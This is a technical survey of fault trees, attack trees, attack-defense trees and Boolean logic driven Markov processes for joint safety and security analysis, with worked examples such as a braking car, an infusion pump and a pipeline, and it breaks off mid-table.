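# Attack-fault trees and attack-defense trees for systems with machine-learned components

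## Fault trees, attack trees and attack-defense trees

A car with automatic emergency braking may fail to brake for a pedestrian because its camera has broken, or because someone has tampered with what a working camera sees, for example by dazzling it with a laser. The pedestrian is in the same danger either way, but engineers have long studied these causes with separate diagrams: fault trees for accidental failures and attack trees for deliberate actions. An attack-fault tree (AFT) puts both under a single hazard. An attack-defense tree (ADT) adds countermeasures to an attack tree. Both inherit much of their mathematics from the fault tree, which Bell Labs introduced in 1961 to study ballistic missiles, according to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* by Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga.

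### Static fault trees

An analyst builds a fault tree downward from one unwanted event, the top event, asking at each stage what could cause the event above. The process stops at the leaves, which are basic accidental failures, such as a burnt-out sensor, usually with a probability or failure rate attached.

Gates connect the leaves to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs when all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs when at least one does. A voting gate, written k/N, needs at least k of its N inputs. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga use a 2/3 gate to model memory failure in a computer that has three memory units and can keep running if any one of them fails. An OR gate over an AND gate for each possible pair would be equivalent, but the diagram would be messier. A tree with only these gates is static, which means the order of the failures makes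 no difference. Dynamic gates, for which order or timing matters, are a later extension.

The choice of top event limits what a fault tree can show. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst finds most credible. One of their sample top events is the catastrophic failure of a submerged submarine. They suggest that the analyst might separate failure under hostile attack from failure under routine operation, whereas attack-fault trees model attacks and faults together.

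For the braking case, let the top event be "the car does not brake for the pedestrian", and suppose that the car can brake on the evidence of either its camera or its radar. Three basic failures are enough for a small tree:

- A: the power supply that feeds both sensors fails, with probability 0.01.
- B: the camera fails, with probability 0.1.
- C: the radar fails, with probability 0.1.

The numbers are invented and far too high for a real car. The top event occurs if A occurs, or if B and C both do.

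The tree's structure function expresses that last sentence as a formula. It takes a value for every leaf, 1 if the leaf has failed and 0 if it has not, and returns 1 exactly when the top event occurs. One can compute it from the leaves up, giving an AND gate the value 1 if all its inputs are 1 and an OR gate the value 1 if any input is 1. For this tree, f(A, B, C) = A ∨ (B ∧ C), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

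A cut set is a set of leaves whose joint failure causes the top event. It is minimal if removing any leaf leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. The set {A, B} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because A is enough by itself. The minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}. Static fault trees are coherent, which means that a further failure never repairs the system. Every combination of failures that causes the top event therefore contains a minimal cut set, so the minimal cut sets fully determine when the top event occurs. Short cut sets deserve attention first, because a cut set with a single member, like {A}, means that one part can bring down the whole system.

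If the leaves fail independently of one another (an assumption that suits worn-out parts better than it suits attackers), the probability follows gate by gate. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so camera and radar both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For an OR gate it is easier to compute the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one:

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0199.

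So the power supply, which fails one time in a hundred, contributes as much to the hazard as the two sensors, which each fail one time in ten. Analysts often approximate the hazard's probability by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which gives 0.02 here. This is slightly too high because it counts twice the case in which all three parts fail. The difference hardly matters when failures are rare, but it grows quickly otherwise. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each, for which the true value is 0.65 but the sum is 1.

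### Shared leaves and binary decision diagrams

Another engineer might draw the tree for the same car differently, starting from the sensors. Each channel, camera or radar, is lost if its sensor fails or the power fails, and the car does not brake if it loses both channels. The formula is now (B ∨ A) ∧ (C ∨ A), which Boolean algebra reduces to A ∨ (B ∧ C). The structure function and minimal cut sets are the same, but leaf A now appears under two gates.

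A diagram like this is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links without loops, rather than a tree in the mathematical sense, where every node has at most one parent. The usual formal definitions of fault trees allow this. For example, Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, define a fault tree as a DAG with a single root and call it "tree-structured" only when no node has more than one parent. Nodes with several parents are hard to avoid in practice because the parts of a real system share power, wiring, clocks and software.

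Gate-by-gate calculation gives the wrong answer for the second drawing. Each OR gate gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109, and the AND gate above them gets 0.109 × 0.109, or about 0.0119, but the true value is 0.0199. Multiplying assumes that the two channels fail independently, when a dead power supply disables both. In an extreme case from Ruijters and Stoelinga, both inputs of an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate then also has probability 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01. Treating a shared leaf as independent events makes the failure probability too low under an AND gate and too high under an OR gate.

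The standard repair is to calculate on the structure function instead of on the drawing. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents that function as a series of yes-or-no tests on the leaves, always in the same order. For the car, test A first. If A has failed, the top event occurs. If not, test B. If B has not failed, the car brakes. If it has, C decides. The probability comes from splitting on one leaf x at a time, a step known as Shannon decomposition:

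P(f) = P(x) × P(f when x has failed) + (1 − P(x)) × P(f when x has not failed).

Splitting on A gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0199 for each engineer's drawing. Each leaf appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so the calculation counts nothing twice.

The same diagram also gives the cut sets. Each path that ends in the top event yields one, made up of the leaves that failed along it. The order A, B, C gives {A} and {B, C} directly, but with the order B, C, A one path yields {A, B}, which is not minimal. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, describe an extra pass that removes such sets if the tree is coherent.

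The order of the tests also affects the size of the diagram. Ruijters and Stoelinga show a fault tree with four leaves whose BDD has thirteen vertices in one order and nine in another. Checking whether an order is the best possible is NP-complete. In the worst case, a BDD grows exponentially with the number of leaves. No method is likely to avoid this kind of growth entirely, since computing the probability of the top event is NP-hard in general, but Dang and colleagues describe the BDD approach as very fast in practice.

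### Attack trees

Weiss brought the idea from safety to security in 1991 with what he called threat logic trees. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), the name "attack trees" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and others. Most people trace the name to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who popularized the method a year later.

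In an attack tree, the top event is the attacker's goal and the leaves are attack steps, which are single deliberate actions. The main example in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. These are alternatives, so an OR gate joins them. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both that someone listens and that the owner says the combination aloud, so an AND gate joins these two conditions.

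Schneier then attaches costs to the leaves. An OR gate costs as much as its cheapest input, and an AND gate costs the sum of its inputs. Among attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest in his example is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person more, so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to make threats instead. A countermeasure against the cheapest attack raises the attacker's cost by no more than the gap to the next cheapest attack, which can be read from the tree.

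Other measures follow the same pattern with different operations at the gates:

| Measure | At an OR gate | At an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | smallest input | sum of inputs |
| Minimum time, one step after another | smallest input | sum of inputs |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | smallest input | largest input |
| Success probability of the best attack | largest input | product of inputs |

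*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants a PIN code. The attacker can either steal the notebook that contains it (success probability 0.07) or both intercept transactions (0.95) and exploit weak encryption (0.01). The second route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the best attack is to steal the notebook, with probability 0.07. The OR gate takes the larger probability here because the analysis assumes the attacker chooses one route, whereas the OR gate of a fault tree combines the probabilities of all its inputs.

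Static attack trees and static fault trees are the same mathematical object when no numbers are attached to them. Budde and colleagues give both a single definition, with the same structure function. A minimal cut set in a fault tree corresponds to a minimal attack in an attack tree, such as {notebook} or {intercept, exploit}. The two models differ in what their leaves represent and in the questions people use them to answer.

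Shared leaves cause the same problem as before. Suppose a goal needs (a or b) and (b or c), where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues work up from the leaves and get 2 + 2 = 4, but the true minimum is 2, because the attacker can perform b once to satisfy both gates. Counting a step twice can only raise the total, so this error always overstates the minimum cost and makes the system look safer than it is. Parallel time is unaffected because it uses the larger of the two values, and the larger of 2 and 2 is still 2. Calculating the cost on the BDD again gives the right answer.

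The meaning of the nodes is less settled. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, found that authors variously describe them as steps, subgoals, undesired events or ways of reaching a goal, sometimes with several meanings in one tree. One published tree about an industrial control system has nodes labelled "Unavailable Network" and "Database". The first is a state of affairs, but the second is a thing, and it is hard to see what its success probability would be. Such labels do little harm in a sketch, but they matter more once a tree mixes attacks with failures. A leaf like "network unavailable" could then be either, and the analyst has to decide which before giving it a number.

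### Attack-defense trees

In the safe example, the higher salary appears only as a changed number on a leaf. *Foundations of Attack-Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Radomirovic, 2010) gave defenses their own nodes. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014), a fuller account, describes a tree with two players, an attacker and a defender, in which every node belongs to one of them. A node can have children of its own type, which break its goal into smaller goals through AND or OR, and one child of the opposite type, joined by a countermeasure link. That child can have its own countermeasure, and so on.

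Their example is a data center that employs a security guard. An intruder can defeat the guard by bribing him, by stealing his keys, or by overpowering him, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. Video cameras with remote surveillance counter all of these. As a formula, the guard protects the building if

guard ∧ ¬[(bribe ∨ steal keys ∨ (outnumber ∧ weapons)) ∧ ¬cameras],

where ¬ means "not". With a guard and no cameras, a bribe makes the square bracket true and the protection fails. With cameras the bracket is false whatever the intruder does, and the guard holds. Kordy and colleagues kept strictly to trees, without shared nodes, for the sake of simplicity.

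More recent definitions allow DAGs. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, draw the countermeasure link as an inhibition gate with two inputs. The output is 1 when the main input is 1 and the blocking input is 0. The similarly named INHIBIT gate in the older *Fault Tree Handbook* works the opposite way, passing a fault on only when its side condition is present. Below, "inhibition gate" has the newer meaning.

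The structure function now depends on which defense steps the defender switches on and which attack steps the attacker performs. Coherence no longer holds over all the leaves together, because switching on a defense step can turn a successful attack into a failed one. A weaker form still holds, in which extra attack steps never make the attack fail once the defenses are fixed. Minimal attacks therefore still make sense against a given set of defenses.

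In Copae and colleagues' example, an attacker needs both login credentials and a decryption key to get a user's data. Training protects against phishing for the credentials. Regular software updates block two other routes, but the attacker can disable the updates by hijacking the domain name system, a step that does nothing else toward the goal. Blackmailing the user has no countermeasure, so the defender has to protect the key to stop a blackmailer.

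The attacker and defender have separate costs, which most earlier methods did not include. The analysis therefore produces a Pareto front instead of a single best answer. This is the set of options that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. For each defense budget, the front gives the highest cost that the defender can force on the attacker.

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that any attack-defense tree can be converted into a game of successive moves between attacker and defender, which one side wins and the other loses, and back again, without changing the outcome.

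### Learned components and attacks on them

None of these definitions depends on what the parts of the system are made of. In the braking car, the part that detects pedestrians in the camera image is probably a neural network. It is a learned component, which means that engineers fitted its behavior to data, here a large number of labeled images, instead of writing its rules by hand. It can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken and nobody has interfered, for example because the light or the clothing is unlike anything in those images.

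An evasion attack alters an input while the system is in use so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not change the model itself. For example, the attacker might use a jacket with a printed pattern that a human driver would hardly notice.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding mislabeled images, so that the trained model misbehaves. The fault may stay hidden until the camera captures a pattern the attacker chose, months after the attacker's last action.

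Leaf B of the small tree, "the camera fails", was therefore too simple. A dead sensor, an ordinary error by the network, a patterned jacket and a poisoned training set can all produce the same output, "no pedestrian". Of these, only the dead sensor is the kind of event fault trees were designed for.

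## Putting attack steps into a fault tree

An OR gate is the simplest way to give one failure several causes, and the first models to combine attacks with failures needed little else. Suppose the analyst of the braking car wants to include a laser attack on the camera. The analyst replaces the leaf "the camera fails" with an OR gate, "the camera channel is lost". Its inputs are the original leaf and the root of an attack tree, "someone dazzles the camera", which the analyst can break down into as many attack steps as necessary. If no accident could plausibly cause the event a leaf describes, the attack tree's root replaces that leaf.

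An attack tree can also include a failure as one branch, when the attack works only if something in the target has already broken. *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems* (Steiner, 2016) considers both arrangements and keeps the fault tree as the main tree because its top events are accidents.

He also compares two ways of building the joint tree. In one, safety engineers and security engineers each draw a complete tree and then look for events that appear in both. This reuses existing work and may overlook less. But an attacker's goal is often to gain access, which may not be a system failure, and two nodes with the same name may mean different things. A safety engineer and a security engineer therefore have to go through the trees by hand.

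Steiner prefers to start from a finished fault tree. Security engineers work down from the top event and ask at each event whether an attacker could also cause it, paying most attention to sensors, actuators and communication links. They check against STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This can overturn earlier judgments, for example if designers left a radio link without a safeguard because it rarely fails by chance. An attacker with a jammer can cause the same failure deliberately.

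### Failure, attack and mixed cut sets

Let the small tree for the car have two more leaves:

- D: someone dazzles the camera with a laser.
- E: someone jams the radar.

The structure function becomes f = A ∨ ((B ∨ D) ∧ (C ∨ E)), where A is still the power failure, B the camera failure and C the radar failure. There are now five minimal cut sets. {A} and {B, C} contain only failures, {D, E} contains only attack steps, and {B, E} and {C, D} contain both. Steiner and Liggesmeyer (2015), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, call these three kinds safety, security and mixed cut sets, and advise engineers to keep a separate list for each.

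Engineers can treat the failure-only sets as they always have, starting with the shortest.

The attack-only sets are less predictable, since nothing inside the system has to break. Steiner and Liggesmeyer note that attack tools become cheaper and that attackers' motives and skills change, so an estimate made at design time may become outdated. They recommend adding a safeguard that would also have to fail, which turns an attack-only set into a mixed one. In the car, this could be a monitor that slows the car down when both sensors go blind. If F is the failure of this monitor, {D, E} becomes {D, E, F}. This helps only if the attacker cannot also disable the monitor, because otherwise an attack-only set remains, with one more step.

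In a mixed set, the probability of the failures limits the probability of the whole set. Dazzling the camera causes the hazard through {C, D} only if the radar is dead, which has probability 0.1, however good the laser is. Making the radar more reliable therefore also protects against laser attacks. But the limit applies only to a single attempt made at a time unrelated to the failure. An attacker who can try every day, or who can tell which cars have a dead radar, has a better than one in ten chance of causing the hazard.

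The classification depends on how the analyst labels the leaves. Steiner and Liggesmeyer define a security event somewhat loosely, as one that an attacker "or a random fault" triggers from outside the system. Under that wording, sunlight that blinds the camera could count as a security event. The classification is more useful if the analyst counts only deliberate actions as attack steps and gives sunlight its own leaf among the failures.

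### From fault trees for security to a single probability

In *Fault trees for security system design and analysis*, Brooke and Paige (2003) applied fault trees from safety engineering to security-critical systems. Their example drew on a public-key cryptosystem, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that unlocks it. The tree had events and gates, as in safety work, but it covered only security, so it did not connect attacks to accidents. The method did not depend on a calculation. According to Steiner, they thought the main benefit was finding out how events relate to one another, and that numbers often add nothing.

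Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian (2009), in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees*, were more optimistic about quantitative analysis. They wanted to calculate the probability that a critical infrastructure control system fails through deliberate acts or random failures, which can combine.

According to Steiner's account of the method, the attack trees have two kinds of leaf, assertions and vulnerabilities. An assertion is a condition that must hold for an attack to be possible. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the analyst records its severity, its likelihood, the components it affects, the resources an attacker needs and the available countermeasures. An operation is an action that requires a combination of assertions and vulnerabilities. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and an OR gate joins it to the matching event in the fault tree. A side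 effect partway up the attack tree can be joined to the fault tree in the same way, because an attacker may cause an accident without intending to. The combined model is called an extended fault tree.

The calculation is then the ordinary one for fault trees. In the car, "the laser has a clear line to the camera" could be an assertion with probability 0.5, and "the camera has no protection against strong light" a vulnerability with probability 0.1. The operation "dazzle the camera" gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Let jamming the radar also have probability 0.05. Each channel is then lost with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and the hazard as a whole has probability

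1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.145 × 0.145) ≈ 0.031,

compared with 0.0199 for failures alone.

A single number is convenient because safety requirements usually set a limit on this probability. But every leaf needs a probability, and the leaves must be independent, an assumption that Kordy and colleagues also note in their survey of attack models. Independence is doubtful here because the person with the laser may well own the jammer too. Steiner's main objection is that Nai Fovino and colleagues acknowledge how hard attack probabilities are to determine, then calculate as if they had them. He adds that they do not sort the cut sets by kind. Sorting matters because the total would still be 0.031 if all of the increase came from {D, E}.

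### Security-enhanced component fault trees

Steiner and Liggesmeyer kept probabilities for failures but gave attacks a coarse rating, such as low, medium or high. They built on component fault trees, in which each part of the system has its own small fault tree with input and output ports. Their extension, the security-enhanced component fault tree, adds the attacker as another component. A vulnerability is an input port on the part under attack, and the attack is a leaf or a small attack tree inside the attacker component. When a new attack becomes known, the engineer adds it to the attacker component and connects it to a new port, without changing the rest of the model.

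The ratings come from expert judgment. Steiner describes one scheme, by Schmittner and colleagues, that scores an attack from 1 to 3 on each of four factors: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how reachable the target is, and how widely available that type of system is. A total of 4 to 6 is low, 7 to 9 is medium, and 10 to 12 is high.

Each cut set then has a pair of values. The first is the product of its failure probabilities, and the second is the lowest rating among its attack steps, on the grounds that an attack is only as likely as its least likely step. Steiner's worked example is a controller whose output value is too high, with these four minimal cut sets:

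| Minimal cut set | Kind | Failure probability | Attack rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller misbehaves | failure | 10⁻⁹ | – |
| Attacker raises a sensor value; error handling is missing | mixed | 10⁻⁷ | low |
| Attacker finds a network socket; fakes a hardware address; gets credentials | attack | – | low |
| Attacker finds the wireless network; breaks its key; gets credentials | attack | – | low |

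The mixed set has one failure, missing error handling, with probability 10⁻⁷, and one attack step, raising the sensor value, with a low rating, so its pair is (10⁻⁷, low). Even if the tampering always succeeded, it would cause the hazard by this route with a probability of only 10⁻⁷. In the third row, the steps are rated medium, high and low, so the set is rated low. One weakness of taking the minimum is that the rating doesn't change when a countermeasure forces the attacker through another step that is no harder than the rest.

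Pairs of probability and attack rating cannot always be ranked. When one set has a higher probability but a lower attack rating than another, the engineer has to decide which value takes priority.

The rule for OR gates is more troublesome. Steiner and Liggesmeyer take the highest rating among the inputs, assuming that the attacker chooses the most promising route. The controller's three attack routes are all rated low, so its top event is low as well. In his thesis, Steiner adds a second rule for several attackers, or for one who tries several routes. It converts the ratings 1, 2 and 3 into thirds, combines them as if they were probabilities, converts the result back to the three-level scale and rounds up. Three low ratings give 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70, and 3 × 0.70 = 2.1 rounds up to 3, so the top event is now high. Steiner concedes that the second rule tends to overestimate on short scales and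 suggests computing both. Here, though, the two results span the whole scale, so computing both doesn't narrow down the rating.

The probability of the top event can also mislead, because the calculation skips every leaf that has no probability. Cut sets that contain only attack steps therefore add nothing to it. In Steiner and Liggesmeyer's example, an infusion pump that gives patients painkillers, the top event is a wrong dose without an alarm. Six of the seven minimal cut sets contain only failures, and their combined probability is about 10⁻⁷. The seventh consists of two attack steps, plugging a cable into the pump and opening a remote-access service that requires no password. Both are rated high, so the pair for the top event is (10⁻⁷, high). An engineer who checked only the first value against a safety limit would approve the pump, even though almost anyone at the bedside could take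 it over.

Steiner also analyzed two larger systems. The first was the emergency stop of RAVON, a 750-kilogram off-road robot. The top event is that the robot does not stop in front of an obstacle. Eleven basic failures and ten attack steps produced 126 minimal cut sets, of which 21 contain only failures, 15 contain only attack steps and 90 contain both. An ordinary fault tree would have produced only the 21 failure-only sets. Three of the attack-only sets have a single member, such as changing the brake parameters. Steiner rated these low because they require physical access, and considered them acceptable as long as that reasoning holds.

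The robot's top event has the pair (1.8 × 10⁻⁴, high), but the two values come from different cut sets. The only sets with a high rating involve jamming the wireless stop button, and each also needs two failures with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or less. No single set combines a likely attack with a fairly likely failure, so the list of sets is a much better guide than the top event's pair.

In the second system, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another and may crash into it. The joint tree for this crash has 124 minimal cut sets, 42 of which contain only attack steps. The following car receives the leader's distance and speed by radio, but it also measures the distance itself, so a false distance can cause a crash only in combination with a second event. For example, one mixed cut set combines a wrong distance from the radio (probability 0.017) with an attack that disables the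 car's own distance sensor (rated high). The speed has no second source, so one false message is enough to cause a crash, whether it comes from a fault (probability 0.015) or from an attacker (rated high). The lack of a second speed source is therefore a design flaw that matters for both safety and security.

Steiner computed the cut sets with an existing fault tree program, ESSaRel, and tagged the attack steps in their text descriptions. The program handled both kinds of leaf identically. He sorted the results afterwards, at first in a spreadsheet.

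### How far merging goes

Most later models also reuse existing parts. *Model-Based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2023) compared fourteen modeling languages, partly by using each to model the same toy example. Most of them combine tree-like models. The languages merge constructs from safety and security, but none has a construct made specifically for the interaction between the two or a measure made for the trade-offs. The survey also found that these interactions are still poorly understood and that large case studies are missing.

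AND and OR gates are enough when an attack causes or completes a failure, as in the trees above. They are not enough when safety and security conflict, as with a door lock that keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. A tree with only AND and OR gates is coherent, meaning that a leaf event can never make the top event less likely, so no single leaf can represent both the lock's good and bad effects. There are also too few large studies. The RAVON tree covers one safety mechanism with 21 leaves, and it is hard to tell from examples of this size whether experts could rate attacks consistently across a whole vehicle.

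More recent work keeps the same basic design. Pekaric and colleagues (2026) still describe the attack-fault tree as a combination of attack trees and fault trees in one formalism. The final report of the SafeSec project, *Integrated Safety and Security Analysis using Attack Model Mining for Self-Adaptive Systems*, is listed in the database of the German Research Foundation (DFG). The project worked on generating joint models semi-automatically from descriptions of a system's data flows and components. This could reduce the effort of building large case studies, but a generated tree still needs some way to represent the door lock.

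## Order and triggers in Boolean logic driven Markov processes

AND and OR gates cannot represent order, just as they cannot represent the door lock. Suppose an attacker who wants to disable the braking car's radar has to get into the car's internal network before working out how to switch the radar off from there. An AND gate joining these two steps shows that both are necessary, but not that one must come first. The structure function takes only a 1 or a 0 for each leaf, so it returns the same value for either order.

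The order of failures can matter too. For example, a backup generator cannot fail while running until the main supply has failed and the generator has started. *A new formalism that combines advantages of fault-trees and Markov models* (Bouissou and Bon, 2003) introduced a way to model such systems that stays almost as readable as a fault tree. The French electricity company EDF has used it for nuclear plants, substations and data centers. *Beyond attack trees* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) adapted it to model attacks.

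### Modes and triggers

A Markov process moves at random between states, and its next move depends only on its present state. A Boolean logic driven Markov process (BDMP) is a fault tree in which each leaf has its own small Markov process. In *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, Kriaa (2016) writes a BDMP as {A, r, T, P}, where A is a coherent fault tree, r is its top event, T is a set of triggers, and P is the set of the leaves' Markov processes.

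A leaf usually has two modes, idle and active, and its process can run differently in each. For example, an attacker makes no progress on an idle attack step.

Triggers, drawn as dashed arrows, control the modes. Each runs from one gate or leaf, its origin, to another, its target. While the origin is false, the target stays idle, and so does every leaf below the target that has no other active gate above it. When the origin becomes true, the target becomes active if at least one gate above the target is active. If a repair makes the origin false again, the target becomes idle again. A trigger cannot point at the top event, and two triggers cannot share a target. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) points out that without triggers, the leaves are independent and the model is an ordinary fault tree with a Markov process at each leaf.

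To see how much a trigger can matter, suppose the time each step against the radar takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 days. The chance of finishing a step within t days of starting it is then 1 − e^(−t/100), which is 0.632 for t = 100. If both steps start on day 0, the chance that both are done by day 100 is 0.632 × 0.632 ≈ 0.40.

Adding a trigger from the first step to the second makes the second start only when the first has succeeded. The attack is unfinished on day 100 if neither step is done, which has probability e^(−1) ≈ 0.368, or if only the first is done, which also has probability 0.368. The chance of success by then is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.368 ≈ 0.26.

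The relative error is larger over short periods. By day 10, the model without a trigger gives a probability of 0.0091, almost twice the 0.0047 from the model with one. It includes the cases in which the second step finishes first, and early on these make up about half of the total. With five equal steps, the overestimate approaches a factor of 120, the number of possible orders, as the period shortens. Kriaa calls the results of an attack tree without triggers "grossly erroneous" when many steps depend on one another.

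### Leaf types

These are the main types of leaf, where λ is a rate and γ a probability:

| Leaf | While idle | When active |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in operation | cannot fail | fails after a random time, on average 1/λ |
| Failure with standby wear | fails at a reduced rate | fails at the full rate |
| Failure on demand | cannot fail | fails at the moment of activation, with probability γ |
| Attacker action | makes no progress | succeeds after a random time, on average 1/λ |
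| Timed security event | can still occur after a period of activity | occurs after a random time, on average 1/λ |
| Instantaneous security event | cannot occur | occurs at the moment of activation, with probability γ |

The first three are basic failures, and the analyst can also give them a repair rate. A generator that may fail to start is a failure on demand. A timed security event is something the attacker needs but does not control. In Kriaa's model of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iranian nuclear sites, one such event is an employee plugging in an infected USB stick, which takes two days on average. The worm then tries to exploit two flaws in Windows, each modeled as an instantaneous event with probability 1/2. With these and other assumed values, the attack's probability of success levels off at 0.6 after about six months. It never reaches 1 because some attempts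 cannot continue, for example when the worm does not find the equipment it was built to attack.

Analyzing a BDMP produces a list of sequences, which contain more information than cut sets. Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès (2015), in *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling*, give the example of an attacker trying to log in to a remote access server. The attacker dials numbers automatically until the server answers, and can then guess the password, trick someone into revealing it, or find and exploit a software flaw. The attack succeeds with probability 0.55 within the period they consider. Dialing followed by guessing contributes 0.27 to this probability, and another 0.13 comes from attackers who find a flaw but guess the password before exploiting it. Both sequences contain the same minimal attack, {dial, guess}, so a list of cut sets would not distinguish them.

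The number of sequences can grow very quickly. Suppose an attack needs any one of ten interchangeable steps and then a final step. Counting every order in which one or more of the ten can occur before the final step gives 9,864,100 sequences. But once one of the ten has succeeded, the others no longer matter, so a program that ignores them examines only ten sequences. Bouissou and colleagues proved that ignoring them does not change the probability of the top event if leaves that have become true stay true, as they do in a pure attack. When parts can be repaired, the result is approximate.

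### Detection and reaction

A defender may notice an attack step when it begins, while it is in progress, when it succeeds, or later. To model this, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou split the active mode into "active undetected" and "active detected". Detection at one leaf moves the whole attack into the detected mode, in which the remaining steps have lower rates or become impossible. The analyst adds a detection rate and a second success rate to each attack leaf without changing the tree's structure.

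In the radar example, suppose the defender notices a step in progress after 100 days on average and can then stop the attack. The attacker has an even chance of finishing each step before detection, so even with unlimited time the attack succeeds with probability 0.25. By day 100 the probability of success is about 0.15, compared with 0.26 without detection.

In this simplified model, every reaction affects the whole attack, and a detected attacker stays detected. Bouissou and colleagues suggested special triggers for reactions that affect only some steps, but had not formalized the triggers.

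### How safety and security measures interact

Kriaa uses Piètre-Cambacédès's list of four ways safety and security can be related. In one of them, conditional dependence, safety requires security or security requires safety. For example, railway signals keep trains safe only if nobody can tamper with the sensor data. A BDMP represents this dependence as a path from the attack step to the loss of the safety function.

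Mutual reinforcement means that a safety measure also helps security, or the reverse. For example, a message authentication code detects both tampering and random transmission errors. In a tree, reinforcement typically appears as an AND gate, because the attacker must also defeat a safety function to cause the hazard.

Safety and security are independent when a measure for one has no effect on the other. A second, identical computer protects against breakdowns, but it may not improve security if it has the same vulnerabilities as the first. Identifying such cases is useful because engineers may otherwise assume that a safety measure has also dealt with a security risk.

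The fourth relation is antagonism, in which safety and security conflict. The standard example is a door lock. Kriaa also repeats a story about a luxury car whose doors unlocked automatically if it rolled over. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, so thieves could unlock it by jumping on the roof.

A BDMP can represent the door with two leaves that share one process. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes this construction. It uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to show the state of a system. Here a single token is at either "locked" or "unlocked". One AND gate joins "fire" to the leaf that is true when the door is locked, and another joins "intruder arrives" to the leaf that is true when it is unlocked. The gates are still only AND and OR, but the two leaves can never be true together.

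Suppose the chance of a fire in a given year is 0.01, the chance of an intruder is 0.1, and an intruder manages to force a locked door three times in ten (these numbers are invented). Compared with always leaving the door unlocked, always locking it lowers the chance of a break-in from 0.1 to 0.03 but raises the chance that someone is trapped in a fire from 0 to 0.01. Many people would not accept that exchange. Locking the door still seems better under this top event, which treats both harms as the same, because the probability of some harm falls from 0.1 to 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.04.

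### The pipeline case study

Kriaa and colleagues applied BDMPs to a larger system, a hypothetical pipeline that carries a polluting substance over hundreds of kilometers. Later work on attack-fault trees uses the same example. Each pump and valve has a small computer, called a remote telemetry unit, that controls it and reads nearby pressure and flow sensors over a wireless link. The units report to a distant control center over a mobile phone network.

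If the pressures at two neighboring units differ by more than a set limit, the pipe has probably broken. The unit alerts the control center, which orders all pumps to stop and all valves to close. A unit can also shut down its own pump or valve and signal its neighbors to do the same, without waiting for the center. Kriaa calls this the reflex action.

The top event is pollution, which occurs if the pipe breaks and this protection does not work. Both can happen by accident, for instance if the pipe breaks from wear while a sensor is giving a wrong reading or a valve is stuck.

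An attacker gains access to a telemetry unit, the control center or one of the communication links, then learns how the system works and disables the protection. The attacker then raises the pumping pressure and suddenly closes a valve downstream. The resulting shock, known as a water hammer, breaks the pipe. Disabling the protection after the break would not make the situation worse, so Kriaa uses a priority AND gate, a dynamic gate whose output is true only if its left input is already true when its right input becomes true.

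In a mixed route, an attacker disables the protection but fails to produce the water hammer, and the pipe later breaks by accident before anyone notices the tampering.

The parameters are estimates. An attack begins once every three years on average, and the pipe breaks by accident once every ten. Gaining access to a telemetry unit takes a day on average, and understanding the system takes another two. The attacker must then falsify the data sent to the control center (probability of success 0.7), the data sent to other units (0.7) and the instructions to the equipment (0.8), raise the pressure (0.8) and close the valve (0.8). All five steps succeed about one time in four. Failures can be repaired, but the model has no defenses that detect an attack.

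With these values, the probability of pollution within a year is 0.0618. The most probable sequence of each kind is:

| Kind | Sequence | Probability in one year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
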